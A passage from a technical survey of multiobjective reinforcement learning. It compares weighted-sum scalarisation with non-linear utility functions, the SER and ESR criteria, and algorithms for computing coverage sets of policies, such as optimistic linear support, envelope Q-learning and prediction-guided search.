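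Lu, Herman and Yu built this bonus into an algorithm called CAPQL and ran it on their four simulated robots, with five training runs for each. It scored higher than two established algorithms that use weighted sums, and its results varied much less between runs than those of the closest competitor. But the bonus also changes the problem. On a one-legged hopping robot, a bonus of 0.8 made learning stable but lowered the final performance. The remedy still uses weighted sums, so it counts in their favour, though a designer who simply adds up the rewards and runs an ordinary algorithm may not get it. (Some popular scalar algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, do include an entropy bonus, for other reasons.)

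The defence fails if randomising is unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medicine, where it may be wrong to decide a patient's treatment by coin toss. It also fails if every run matters. For example, a shoe seller who receives either ten left shoes or ten right shoes never has a pair to sell. Even when the defence succeeds, someone has to find both A and B and work out how often to use each. An ordinary algorithm with one set of weights returns one policy, so an operator who wants the mixture needs something close to a multi-policy method.

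### When plain sums beat the specialists

Researchers in multi-task learning, a neighbouring field, have tested the weighted sum much more thoroughly. They train one neural network to do several jobs, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating how far away they are. Each task has a loss, a measure of error that training should reduce, and the traditional method minimises a weighted sum of the losses. Over several years, researchers published specialised optimisers that treat the tasks as separate objectives. Many calculate a gradient for each task, the direction in which to adjust the network to reduce that task's loss, and then try to resolve conflicts between the gradients. Their inventors usually reported that these optimisers beat the plain sum.

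Two large studies in 2022 found that specialised optimisers were not consistently better than adding up the task losses. In one of them, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) gave every task a weight of one and added standard techniques against overfitting, which is when a network fits its training data too closely. They suggest that the specialised optimisers had worked partly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do.

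Unlike most work on this question, the paper included reinforcement learning. On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, again no specialised optimiser was significantly better than the plain sum, with either 10 tasks or 50. On the 50 tasks, one run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while three of the specialised methods needed more than a week. On a set of face photographs with 40 attributes to recognise, a method called PCGrad was roughly 35 times slower than the sum. Shimon Whiteson, who co-wrote the paper, had also co-written the 2013 survey by Roijers and colleagues, so the criticism came partly from someone who had worked on multiple objectives.

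In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) varied the weights instead of fixing them at one. They trained 54 networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, using nine mixtures of training examples, from 10% to 90% French, and six learning rates for each mixture. The best results formed a trade-off curve, and every specialised method landed on that curve, not beyond it.

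Xin and colleagues also suggest that uneven tuning may explain the earlier successes. The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far the network moves at each update. Trying only three widely spaced rates produced six to seven times as much variation as rerunning the same setup with different random numbers. A researcher who tuned a new method carefully and the plain sum carelessly could easily see an improvement that wasn't there. Calculating separate gradients also cut the training speed from about 12 steps a second to 5. When Xin and colleagues used that extra computing time to train a larger network instead, both translations improved.

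Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) soon published a theoretical reply, *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. They studied simple linear networks that are too small to do every task well, and showed that the reachable results form several curved surfaces and that the valleys where these surfaces meet can contain undominated solutions. As with the hollow around C, no weights can reach the balanced solutions in these valleys.

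Hu and colleagues confirmed this on real data from a robot arm, using a deliberately tiny network to predict three of its joint forces. They tried 100,000 random sets of task weights. The solutions gathered near the corners and edges of the front, where the network does well on one or two tasks and poorly on the rest. Two specialised methods found balanced solutions in the middle. Choosing at random between two trained networks fills the valleys, as the coin toss does for A and B. Hu and colleagues say they don't aim to refute the findings of Xin and colleagues, which came from much larger, nonlinear networks.

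More recent work suggests that the answer depends on how hard the tasks are and how well the researcher chooses the weights. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025) compared 16 methods, including the plain sum. Equal weights did as well as the other methods when a network had two similar tasks, but fell behind on street scenes after the researchers added a third task and raised the number of object types from 7 to 19. Well-chosen fixed weights remained competitive, although searching for them becomes impractical with many tasks. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) found that good weights tend to give the tasks' gradients similar sizes, and they propose using this and related measurements to choose weights without the search.

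All this came too late to cause the neglect of multiobjective reinforcement learning, but it shows that a researcher could have good reasons to keep adding up the objectives. A more elaborate method may need ten times the computing resources and lose its advantage once the simple one is properly tuned.

Results from multi-task learning are weaker evidence about trade-offs between things people want, because the tasks conflict largely through sharing a network of limited size. Hu and colleagues note that a wide enough network can reach the best result on every task at once, in which case the Pareto front is a single point and any weights will reach it. The Meta-World tasks are similar, since a robot arm that learns to open a door needn't get worse at pressing a button. A reservoir operator, however, faces a trade-off that a larger network can't remove, because keeping the water high generates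 more electricity but leaves less room for a flood.

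## What goes wrong when preferences are not a weighted sum

When the utility function isn't a weighted sum, the scores of the single steps usually don't add up to the score of the total, as the shoe seller found. Roijers and colleagues give another example, using a version of the Chebyshev function with $\mathbf{p}$ as the ideal point:

$$u(\mathbf{V}) = -\max_i w_i\,|p_i - V_i| \;-\; \epsilon \sum_i w_i\,|p_i - V_i|$$

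The second term, with a very small $\epsilon$, ensures that an improvement on any objective raises the utility. Suppose that the ideal is (3, 3), both weights are 0.5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. An agent earns (0, 3) on one step and (3, 0) on the next, without discounting. Its total equals the ideal, so the utility is 0. But each step falls short by 3 on one objective and scores −1.515, so the two steps' scores add up to −3.03.

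Scoring each step separately can make an algorithm choose the wrong policy. Suppose a second policy earns (1, 1) on each of the two steps. Its total of (2, 2) has a utility of −0.51, so the user prefers the first policy. Scored step by step, the second policy gets −2.04 and the first gets −3.03, so an agent trained on those scores would learn the second.

Without additivity, the Bellman equation no longer applies, and there may be no optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from D. J. White with a single state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). An agent that must always take the same action can get a balanced result only from the third, which is worth (10, 10) with a discount factor of 0.9. Alternating between the first two is worth about (15.8, 14.2), but the agent then has to know which action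 it took last, and the state doesn't include that information.

### Average first or score first

A non-linear utility function also raises a question that doesn't arise with a weighted sum. When results vary from run to run, the designer has to decide whether to average them before or after applying the utility function. If $\mathbf{G}$ is the vector of returns from one run, the two options are

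$$\text{SER} = u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

The scalarised expected return (SER) is the utility of the average result, and the expected scalarised return (ESR) is the average of the utilities of the single runs. They can differ enormously. Here are three options from the earlier example, with the smaller of the two amounts as the utility:

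| Policy | Average result | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on every run | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C on every run | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| A or B, by coin toss before each run | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The coin toss is the best policy under SER, but it ties for the worst under ESR because every run leaves one of the goods at zero.

SER is appropriate when the user cares about average results over many runs. A commuter may drive because it is faster on average, and accept an occasional long delay. ESR is appropriate when each run matters by itself. Hayes and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where patients care about their own cure and side effects rather than the average across the hospital. The same problem can call for either criterion. A daily traveller might want to balance cost and comfort over the month or on each trip.

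The two criteria also cause different difficulties for an algorithm, since ESR requires the agent to remember what it has already earned, while SER requires it to consider what happens on other runs.

### Remembering past rewards

Vamplew and Foale show the need for memory with a two-step example. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever the agent does. On the second step, the agent chooses between an action that gives (4, 0) and one that gives (0, 4). The utility is again the smaller of the two totals, under ESR. An agent that remembers the first reward chooses the other one and always finishes with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. An agent that sees only its current state can't tell which reward it needs. However it chooses, even at random, it will be wrong half the time and finish with (8, 0) or (0, 8), so its average utility is 2.

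The usual remedy is an augmented state, which combines the state of the environment with the rewards collected so far:

$$s_t^{A} = \Big(s_t,\; \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i \mathbf{r}_i\Big)$$

Peter Geibel introduced the term in 2006. Vamplew and Foale note some exceptions where the agent doesn't need the extra information, such as tasks that give no reward until the last step.

Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state needs its rewards for as long as it operates, because it has to keep a running total of them. They say nobody had reported this consequence, although researchers have used augmented states for years. An ordinary agent needs rewards only while it is learning, so its designers can switch them off after training and it will keep following its policy.

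This doesn't matter in a video game or in online trading, where the reward is as easy to compute after training as before, but it could matter a lot for a robot. Researchers have trained robots to fold clothes, open doors and handle liquids with the help of thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers that served only to calculate the reward. A customer won't want to install all of that at home, and even if they did, a sensor might fail.

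Vamplew and Foale suggest training a second model to predict the rewards, which should be fairly easy because the designers have real examples from training. But the model would predict the average reward for a step, which can be useless under ESR. In the example, it would predict (2, 2) for the first step, a reward that never occurs. The agent has never encountered that total in training, and the prediction doesn't help it choose, so it again averages 2.

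An extended version of the example adds a safe route that always pays a total of (3, 3). An agent that can see its rewards should ignore this route, because the other one can get it 4 every time. An agent that can't see them should take the safe route, since 3 is better than an average of 2. So designers who expect to lose access to the rewards should train the agent on predicted rewards from the start. Otherwise it will learn a policy that works only while it can see the real ones.

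All of this reasoning is based on small examples, and Vamplew and Foale don't estimate how many applications the problem affects. Their argument is also too recent to have discouraged earlier researchers. If the problem really went unreported for 20 years, one possible reason is that very few people have used such agents outside a simulator.

The need for memory comes from the preference, so a scalar reward that expressed the same preference would also require memory. People who use single-reward methods avoid this difficulty mostly by replacing the goal with a weighted sum.

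### Decisions that depend on other runs

Under SER, memory isn't enough. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a small problem called Space Traders. A ship makes a delivery from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can fly direct, take an indirect route or teleport, and these options differ in speed and in the risk of losing the ship. This gives nine possible policies. The user wants the fastest policy that succeeds on at least 88% of trips, which is to fly out direct and return by the indirect route.

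A multiobjective form of Q-learning ended with the right policy in only one of 20 training runs of 20,000 trips each. Usually it learned to fly out by the indirect route and return by the direct one, which is safe enough but slower.

The agent makes its mistake at planet B, where it takes the direct route home because that route meets the 88% requirement and is faster than the indirect one. With that choice fixed, the only way to keep the whole journey above 88% is to fly out by the indirect route. To learn that it should return by the slower route, the agent would have to take into account the trips on which it never reached B, since the direct flight out fails one time in ten. But Q-learning chooses each action from the estimates for the current state, which don't account for trips that ended earlier. The agent in this experiment had an augmented state, but it didn't help because the reward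 for success comes only at the end, so every ship that reaches B has collected zero so far.

Ding and colleagues tried three remedies, each with a learning rate that fell to zero over the course of training so that the estimates would settle down. (With this change alone, the standard method chose the same wrong policy in all 20 runs.)

The first remedy was to deduct a point whenever the ship was lost. This worked in all 20 runs, because the agent now arrived at B with a record of the risk it had taken. But adding one more stop on the direct route, which delayed the loss by a step, sent the agent back to the wrong policy. The second remedy was a new algorithm that keeps averages over all trips, including those that never reach the current state. It also found the best policy every time on the original problem, but failed when the times for the two legs were swapped. Its averages included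 the agent's random exploratory actions, which made the agent's policy look riskier than it was.

The third was to make the agent choose one of the nine complete policies before each trip and stick to it. This found the best policy in all but one run across every version of the problem, which confirms that choosing step by step caused the trouble. But it is infeasible for larger problems, because the number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Three actions and 20 states give about 3.5 billion policies. Ding and colleagues also discuss K-learning, a 2024 method that usually finds the right policy on such problems but needs memory that grows exponentially with the number of states.

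### Small errors with large costs

The falling learning rate mattered because every learning agent works with estimates, and with a non-linear utility function, a small error in an estimate can lead to a large loss of utility. With a scalar reward, if an error of 0.5 is enough to make the agent choose the wrong action, the two actions were within 0.5 of each other, so the user loses at most 0.5. The same argument works for a weighted sum.

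When the utility function has a threshold, a small estimation error can cause a large loss. Ding and colleagues describe a choice between an action worth (10, 5) and one worth (8.5, 6). The utility is the second number, minus 100 if the first is below a threshold, which has to be about 8.8 for the example to work (the paper prints 0.88). The first action has a utility of 5 and the second −94. If the agent overestimates the first number of the second action by 0.5, it calculates that action's utility as 6 and chooses it, which leaves the user's utility 99 lower than the first action would have.

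In Space Traders, such errors kept changing which policy the agent rated best. When Ding and colleagues used a constant learning rate, even the agent that chose among complete policies ended with the wrong one in several runs. In one run, a few lucky trips in a row twice led it to rate flying direct both ways as safe enough, although that policy fails the requirement.

Averaging can also make an action look better than any of its results. An agent that gets (4, 0) about as often as (0, 4) after the same action will learn an estimate near (2, 2). If utility is the smaller of the two amounts, that estimate has a utility of about 2, although every actual result has a utility of 0. Vamplew and his colleagues call this value interference, and it can't happen with a weighted sum.

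Space Traders is tiny, and Ding and colleagues tested only one kind of utility function, which they chose partly because earlier work had found it especially sensitive to errors. A smoother function would probably have given better results. But they used a separate table entry for every state, and they expect the problem to be worse with neural networks, which add further errors. They think researchers may have overlooked the problem because the field's usual test problems contain little randomness.

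### Remedies for single runs

Under ESR, adding the time step and a running total for each objective to the state makes the problem an ordinary one again. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) rewards each action with the amount by which it raises the utility of the running totals, much as Bowling and colleagues did for rewards that depend on the whole history. The agent has to remember nothing else, and any standard algorithm can learn from the new rewards. Kim and colleagues studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data, and they found no earlier method that could do this for ESR.

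Tracking a total for each objective multiplies the number of states. If the agent rounds each total to a whole number from 0 to 100, every original state becomes 10,201 states with two objectives and more than ten billion with five.

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, worked out what this means for the time an algorithm needs. They replaced the Bellman equation with a longer one, in which the value of a state also depends on the accumulated reward $\mathbf{R}$ and the number of steps left, $t$:

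$$V^*(s, \mathbf{R}, t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; V^*\big(s',\, \mathbf{R} + \gamma^{T-t}\,\mathbf{r}(s,a),\, t-1\big)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the task, and when no steps are left the value is simply $u(\mathbf{R})$. Their algorithm, RAVI, rounds the accumulated rewards down to a grid with spacing $\alpha$ and solves the equation backwards from the end. Its running time is proportional to

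$$|S|^2\,|A|\,(T/\alpha)^d$$

for $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $d$ objectives. They proved that with a fine enough grid the policy comes as close to the best one as the user likes. The time grows only moderately with the number of states, whereas checking every possible history would take exponentially longer as the task got longer. But it does grow exponentially with the number of objectives. The guarantee also requires a smooth utility function, so it doesn't cover a hard threshold like the one in Space Traders.

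*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Tian, Peng and Fain, 2022), showed that for one common measure of fairness, no efficient algorithm can be expected to get close to the best policy in general. The two results are compatible because RAVI is efficient only when there are few objectives.

They tested RAVI on a simulated taxi that serves several queues of passengers and should treat the queues fairly. The score is the geometric mean of the rewards from each queue, so it is zero on any run that neglects one of them:

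| Queues | RAVI | Best other method | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 6.41 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0 |

With equal weights, the weighted sum always left some queue unserved. RAVI didn't score highest on every measure, however. When the score was the smallest reward from any queue, a taxi with two queues scored 4.07 by serving each in turn for a fixed time, against 3.00 with RAVI. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the experiments used a coarser grid than the guarantee requires. RAVI also starts with a complete description of the environment, and the test problems had no randomness. It ran about 560 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary one, which helps when the number of objectives is fixed, but the computation grows exponentially with that number and soon outweighs the speedup.

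### Remedies for averages

Under SER, the most promising methods adjust the policy as a whole. Policy-gradient methods do this by repeatedly changing the policy slightly in the direction that increases its value. For a utility $u$ of the average returns $V_1, \dots, V_d$, that direction is

$$\nabla u(\mathbf{V}) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\partial u}{\partial V_i}\,\nabla V_i$$

Each update therefore uses a weighted sum, but the weights change as the policy does. If the utility is $\log V_1 + \log V_2$ and the current averages are 8 and 2, the weights are 1/8 and 1/2, so the agent works mostly on the second objective. As the averages become more equal, so do the weights. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Non-Linear Scalarization* (Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan, 2022) proposed methods of this kind, including one that trains a separate value estimator for each objective.

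The weights depend on averages that the agent can only estimate, which introduces a bias. Suppose the true average of the second good is 2, but a small sample gives 1 or 3 with equal probability. The estimate is right on average, but the weight is then 1 or 1/3, which averages 0.67 instead of the correct 0.5. The agent will overvalue the second good however many updates it makes, unless each update uses a large sample.

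Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, calculated that earlier methods needed roughly $1/\epsilon^4$ samples to get within $\epsilon$ of the best utility, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for a scalar reward. Halving the error therefore took 16 times as much data instead of four times as much. They found a way to imitate large samples with much less data, which brings the rate down to $1/\epsilon^2$. They also proved that this correction is unnecessary if the utility function is smooth enough, because most of the bias then cancels out. The March 2026 result thus removed a long-standing theoretical disadvantage of non-linear methods for smooth utility functions with diminishing returns, an important class of preferences that again excludes thresholds.

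Some utility functions allow a shortcut. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper on maximising the smallest average return, turns the problem into a search for weights. For each set of weights, an ordinary algorithm finds the highest weighted score, and the search picks the weights that make this score lowest. With policies A, B and C, the highest score is the larger of $10w$ and $10(1-w)$, which is lowest at $w = 0.5$, where it equals 5. The coin toss between A and B also achieves 5 under SER. But A, B and all their mixtures tie at those weights, so the agent still has to find the right mixture.

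Researchers are still working on guarantees for larger problems. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) includes the weighted sum among its examples, as the case equivalent to standard reinforcement learning. Practical methods also have trouble with noise. Peng, Pauwels and Baier (2025) designed the method in *Multi-objective utility actor critic with utility critic for nonlinear utility function* partly to cope with the high variance of multiobjective learning.

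A designer may reasonably choose a weighted sum anyway. Hayes and colleagues concede that in some applications it loses little, even when it doesn't quite match what the user wants. Many multiobjective researchers make the same choice. Ding and colleagues list five well-known methods from 2019 to 2023 that keep the rewards separate but assume the user's utility is a weighted sum, and so avoid the problems with memory, averages and thresholds. The estimated 1% includes this kind of research too, so the difficulty of non-linear preferences can't be the main reason so few people use vector rewards.

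## Why computing a whole set of policies is expensive

Even researchers who assume that utility is a weighted sum of the objectives usually want a good policy for every set of weights, because they don't yet know which weights the user will choose. Covering every set of weights can take many policies, and other utility functions can require far more.

The goal is a coverage set, a set of policies that contains a best one for every utility function under consideration. In the earlier example with A (10, 0), B (0, 10), C (4, 4) and D (3, 3), either A or B is best for every weighted sum, so together they form a convex coverage set. If the utility could be any increasing function, C will be best for some users, and A, B and C together form a Pareto coverage set. When several policies tie, a coverage set needs only one of them.

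### How assumptions change the size of the set

Roijers and colleagues classify problems by whether the user knows the trade-off before training, whether the utility function is a weighted sum, and whether the policy may randomise. In this version of their table, a "simple" policy is a deterministic one that depends only on the current state:

| Utility function | May the policy randomise? | Trade-off known | Trade-off unknown |
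|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Makes no difference | One simple policy | Convex coverage set of simple policies |
| Any increasing function | Yes | A random mixture of simple policies | Convex coverage set of simple policies, which the user can mix |
| Any increasing function | No | One deterministic policy, which may change over time | Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies, which may change over time |

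The table applies when users care about average results, not single runs.

The bottom right cell is the expensive one. Suppose an agent makes $n$ choices in a row, numbered from 0 to $n-1$, and choice $i$ pays $2^i$ points to whichever of two objectives the agent picks. With three choices the payments are 1, 2 and 4, so the first objective can get any total from 0 to 7, and the second gets the rest. In general, the possible results are

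$$\mathbf{V} = (k,\; 2^n - 1 - k), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, 2^n - 1$$

and exactly one deterministic policy leads to each of them, because the choices are the binary digits of $k$. More for one objective always means less for the other, so no policy dominates any other and all $2^n$ of them are on the Pareto front. Ten choices make 1,024 undominated policies. Thirty choices make more than a billion, although the agent only ever has to decide in 30 states.

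If the utility is a weighted sum, only two of these policies are needed. With ten choices and a weight of $w$ on the first objective, the score is $wk + (1-w)(1023-k)$. The best policy gives everything to the first objective when $w$ is above 0.5 and everything to the second when it is below. At exactly 0.5, all 1,024 policies score 511.5, so either of those two is still optimal.

Users who need a deterministic policy and don't have a weighted sum can still get by with fewer than 1,024 if they accept a small loss. An $\epsilon$-approximate front contains, for every possible policy $\pi'$, some policy $\pi$ that falls short of it by at most $\epsilon$ on each objective:

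$$V_i^{\pi} + \epsilon \;\geq\; V_i^{\pi'} \quad \text{for every objective } i$$

In the example, a policy with total $k$ can stand in for all those with totals from $k - \epsilon$ to $k + \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 51$, about 5% of the points available, each policy covers 103 totals, so ten policies cover all the totals.

Knowing more about the user can also shrink the set. Roijers and colleagues describe a fairness assumption, under which a more equal split of the same total is always better. Every policy in the example has the same total, so only the two most equal ones remain, with values (511, 512) and (512, 511).

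| Assumption about the user (ten choices, two objectives) | Policies needed |
|---|---|
| Any increasing utility function, no randomising | 1,024 |
| The same, but a shortfall of 51 points on each objective is acceptable | 10 |
| Weighted sum | 2 |
| Prefers equal splits | 2 |

The approximation isn't safe for every user, even though it looks like a good trade-off. A shortfall of 51 points could be a large loss for someone whose utility drops sharply below a threshold.

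### Sets of vectors in every state

One way to compute a coverage set is to take an ordinary algorithm that keeps one number for each action in each state, and make it keep a set of vectors there instead. Barrett and Narayanan's convex hull value iteration, published in 2008, does this for weighted sums when the environment's probabilities are known. If action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to state $s'$, the update is

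$$\mathcal{Q}(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; \text{prune}\Big(\, \mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma \bigcup_{a'} \mathcal{Q}(s',a') \,\Big)$$

The algorithm gathers all the vectors available in the next state, discounts them, adds the immediate reward to each, and deletes those that aren't best for any weights. If an action can lead to several states, the algorithm has to combine the vectors in every possible way, taking one from each state. Three possible next states with ten vectors each give 1,000 combinations before any are deleted.

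In the example with ten choices, two vectors per state are enough. But if the algorithm keeps the whole Pareto front by deleting only dominated vectors, the set doubles with each step back from the end, growing from 2 vectors to 1,024.

The growth is worse in tasks that never end. In D. J. White's single-state problem, two of the actions give rewards of (3, 0) and (0, 3). After 20 updates, sequences of these two actions alone produce $2^{20}$ undominated vectors, over a million. With a discount factor of 0.9, those 20 steps still leave out about 12% of the return. White proposed a method of this kind in 1982 and expected it to reach acceptable approximations before the number of vectors grew too large. Roijers and colleagues, however, consider it feasible only for small problems.

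White and Kim tried another approach in 1980. They supposed that only one of the objectives is real and that the agent doesn't know which. The weight on each objective is then treated as the probability that it is the real one, and the problem can be solved with algorithms that already existed for acting under partial information. This works, but those algorithms solve a much harder general problem. They allow for the agent learning more about which objective is real as it acts, which never happens here.

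Algorithms that learn from experience must also estimate the vectors. Roijers and colleagues report that a 2009 method by Hiraoka and colleagues could accumulate vectors without limit, so it dropped those that contributed little, but this required tuning many settings. A 2012 method by Mukai and colleagues picked one stored vector at random and deleted all others close to it.

Both of those methods assumed weighted sums. In 2013 Roijers and colleagues knew of no method that learned a whole Pareto front from value estimates, but Van Moffaert and Nowé published one, Pareto Q-learning, the following year. It keeps a set of undominated vectors for each action in each state, and stores the average immediate reward separately from the vectors of future rewards. To follow one of the resulting policies, the agent must track which vector it is pursuing at each step. The method's main weakness is how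 much memory it needs, as Shah and Jeewa found on Four-Room, and a table of this kind doesn't work for a robot whose joint angles vary continuously.

### Many ordinary runs

A designer can avoid storing sets by running a single-objective algorithm once for each of many weight settings. Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, call this an outer-loop method because the algorithm runs inside a loop over the weights. In 2005, Natarajan and Tadepalli reduced the computation this takes by starting each run from the policy already learned for the most similar weights.

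There are infinitely many weights, so a designer who tries a fixed list can't be sure of finding every useful policy. Roijers and colleagues wrote in 2013 that covering all weights with a finite number of runs would be a nontrivial result. Optimistic linear support, which Roijers and others developed soon afterwards, does this by using the results so far to choose each new set of weights.

The method works because each policy's score is a straight line when plotted against the weight. Suppose the available policies are A (10, 0), B (0, 10) and a compromise, C (6, 6). The first two runs use weights of 1 and 0 on the first good, and find A and B. Their lines cross at $w = 0.5$, where both score 5. If an undiscovered policy beats both A and B at some weight, it must also beat them at this crossing, so the method runs there next and finds C. C's line crosses the other two at 0.4 and 0.6. Runs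 at those two weights find nothing better, so the search ends after five runs.

With two objectives and a perfect single-objective solver, finding $m$ policies this way takes at most $2m - 1$ runs, one to discover each policy and one to check each of the $m - 1$ crossings. The example with 1,024 undominated policies takes three runs. The method is called "optimistic" because it calculates the largest improvement still possible at each crossing and tries the crossing with the highest value first. A designer who stops early therefore knows how much improvement might be missing.

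But neural networks rarely find the best policy for given weights. If a run at a crossing fails to find (6, 6), the method wrongly rules out any better policy there. The number of crossings also grows quickly with the number of objectives.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* covers a related approach from multiobjective optimisation. The designer splits the problem into single-objective problems, each weighting the objectives differently, and solves them in parallel. Problems with similar weights are called neighbours, and the designer reuses what is learned on one for the others, assuming their solutions are similar. The runs are easy to spread over many computers. However, the best policy can change completely between two nearly equal sets of weights, and then a neighbour's solution is a poor starting point.

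Learning extra policies may also require extra experience, which is often scarcer than computing time. A reservoir operator, for example, can rent more processors but has to wait for more years of rainfall. Roijers and colleagues point out that the agent can avoid needing extra experience by learning a model of the environment and planning with it for any weights, or by using an algorithm such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy from data gathered by another.

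### One network for every weight

An agent can also learn a single network that takes the weights as an input. Castelletti and colleagues, who work on reservoirs, did this with recorded data in 2011, adding randomly chosen weights to each training example. The best-known modern version is envelope Q-learning, from 2019, by Runzhe Yang, Xingyuan Sun and Karthik Narasimhan. Its network estimates the vector $\mathbf{Q}(s, a, \mathbf{w})$, the returns the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible for weights $\mathbf{w}$. The update moves this estimate towards

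$$\mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\, \mathbf{w}'} \; \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w}')$$

Envelope Q-learning compares actions using what the network has learned for other weights $\mathbf{w}'$ as well as the current weights $\mathbf{w}$, and uses whichever scores best under $\mathbf{w}$. A simpler method would compare only the actions for $\mathbf{w}$. If the agent finds a good compromise while training with equal weights, Envelope Q-learning can use it immediately when one objective's weight is 0.55.

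A single network that takes the weights as input gives the user a policy for any weights without further training, and the memory required doesn't grow with the number of policies. But the network has to represent behaviours that may differ sharply, and it only learns well for weights similar to those it was trained on. It also only handles preferences that can be written as a weighted sum of the objectives.

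Choosing the training weights well can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs. GPI-LS, a 2023 method, trains next on the weights with the largest expected improvement. It needs very little data, but its calculations are slow. In *Momba*, Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues (2026) tried to run it for 300,000 steps on simulated robots, but it had not finished after 120 hours. They also note that GPI-LS takes extra steps to evaluate its policies, which its published training curves apparently don't count.

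### Populations of policies

PGMORL, a prediction-guided search method that Jie Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a population of separate networks. After each round, it fits a simple model to the results so far and uses it to predict how much each policy would gain on each objective if training continued with particular weights. It then trains the combinations of policy and weights that should improve the Pareto front most.

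Hu and Luo found that the predictions could be wrong and that the search sometimes got stuck. Their own method calculates a direction that improves all objectives at once. If $\nabla J_i$ is the change to the network that most increases objective $i$, the method looks for the mixture of these changes with the smallest length:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \Big\| \sum_i \alpha_i \nabla J_i \Big\|^2 \qquad \text{with } \alpha_i \geq 0 \text{ and } \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

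If the shortest mixture of the objectives' gradients has a length above zero, a small step along it improves every objective. If its length is zero, no small step improves them all, and the policy may already be on the front. Training eight policies at a time with this method gave better fronts than prediction-guided search on all seven robot tasks tested, though the difference was tiny on one of them. Raising the number of policies from six to ten improved the score by only 2% to 3% on the two robots checked. The population can therefore be fairly small, but every policy in it still has to be trained.

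Štafa and colleagues' comparison gives an idea of the costs. The figures are for simulated robots, and a step is one action by the robot:

| Method | Networks trained | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-guided search | 6–15 | 12–120 million |
| DPMORL (separate policies for learned utility functions) | 10 | 10 million |
| CAPQL (one network, with the weights as input) | 1 | 1 million |
| GPI-LS (one network, with chosen practice weights) | 1 | 0.2 million |

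Prediction-guided search produced better fronts than CAPQL on six of the seven tasks, so its extra computation was often worthwhile. The number of steps is also an incomplete measure of computation, since GPI-LS took the fewest steps but had a long running time.

### More than four objectives

Most of these algorithms have only faced problems with two to four objectives, according to *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Its authors, Giseung Park and Youngchul Sung, mention a jet engine controller with eight objectives and military planning with dozens. A simple count shows why more objectives are a problem. If a designer varies each weight in steps of 0.1 and the weights must add up to 1, the number of settings is:

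| Objectives | Weight settings |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 66 |
| 4 | 286 |
| 5 | 1,001 |
| 16 | 3,268,760 |

A network that takes the weights on the objectives as input doesn't need a separate training run for each setting, but it must be trained on a good selection of them.

Park and Sung tested a problem with sixteen objectives, a simulated road junction where the agent controls the lights and each objective is the waiting time in one incoming lane. Because waiting times in different lanes are related, Park and Sung compressed the sixteen rewards into four, each a weighted average of the originals, and trained an agent on those with envelope Q-learning. The method learns the weights during training, choosing ones that let a second network reconstruct the sixteen rewards from the four as accurately as possible.

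The averages must give every lane a positive weight. Then any policy that dominated the agent's on the original sixteen objectives would also score higher on all four averages, and the agent would have preferred it. Standard compression methods don't guarantee positive weights, and one of them, principal component analysis, scored zero on the junction.

Hypervolume, which measures the region of possible results that a set of policies dominates, was 37.9 times as large with compression as without it. Volume grows very fast in sixteen dimensions, so making a sixteen-dimensional box about 25% longer on every side increases its volume by about the same factor. The uncompressed method's results also varied a lot from run to run. Compression still improved the results, but it limits the user's choices, because the agent can pursue only mixtures of four fixed ways of weighting the lanes. An operator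 who wants to clear one particular lane for ambulances may find that no mixture does this.

### Cheaper methods in 2026

Štafa and colleagues suspected that finding a set of policies takes so much computation partly because the networks are outdated. Researchers working on scalar rewards had spent several years improving their networks, while multiobjective researchers mostly kept to small, plain ones. Their algorithm, Momba, changes little in CAPQL except the network and what it predicts. It rescales the network's inputs and internal values to keep them in a steady range, and it predicts the whole spread of possible scores instead of only the average.

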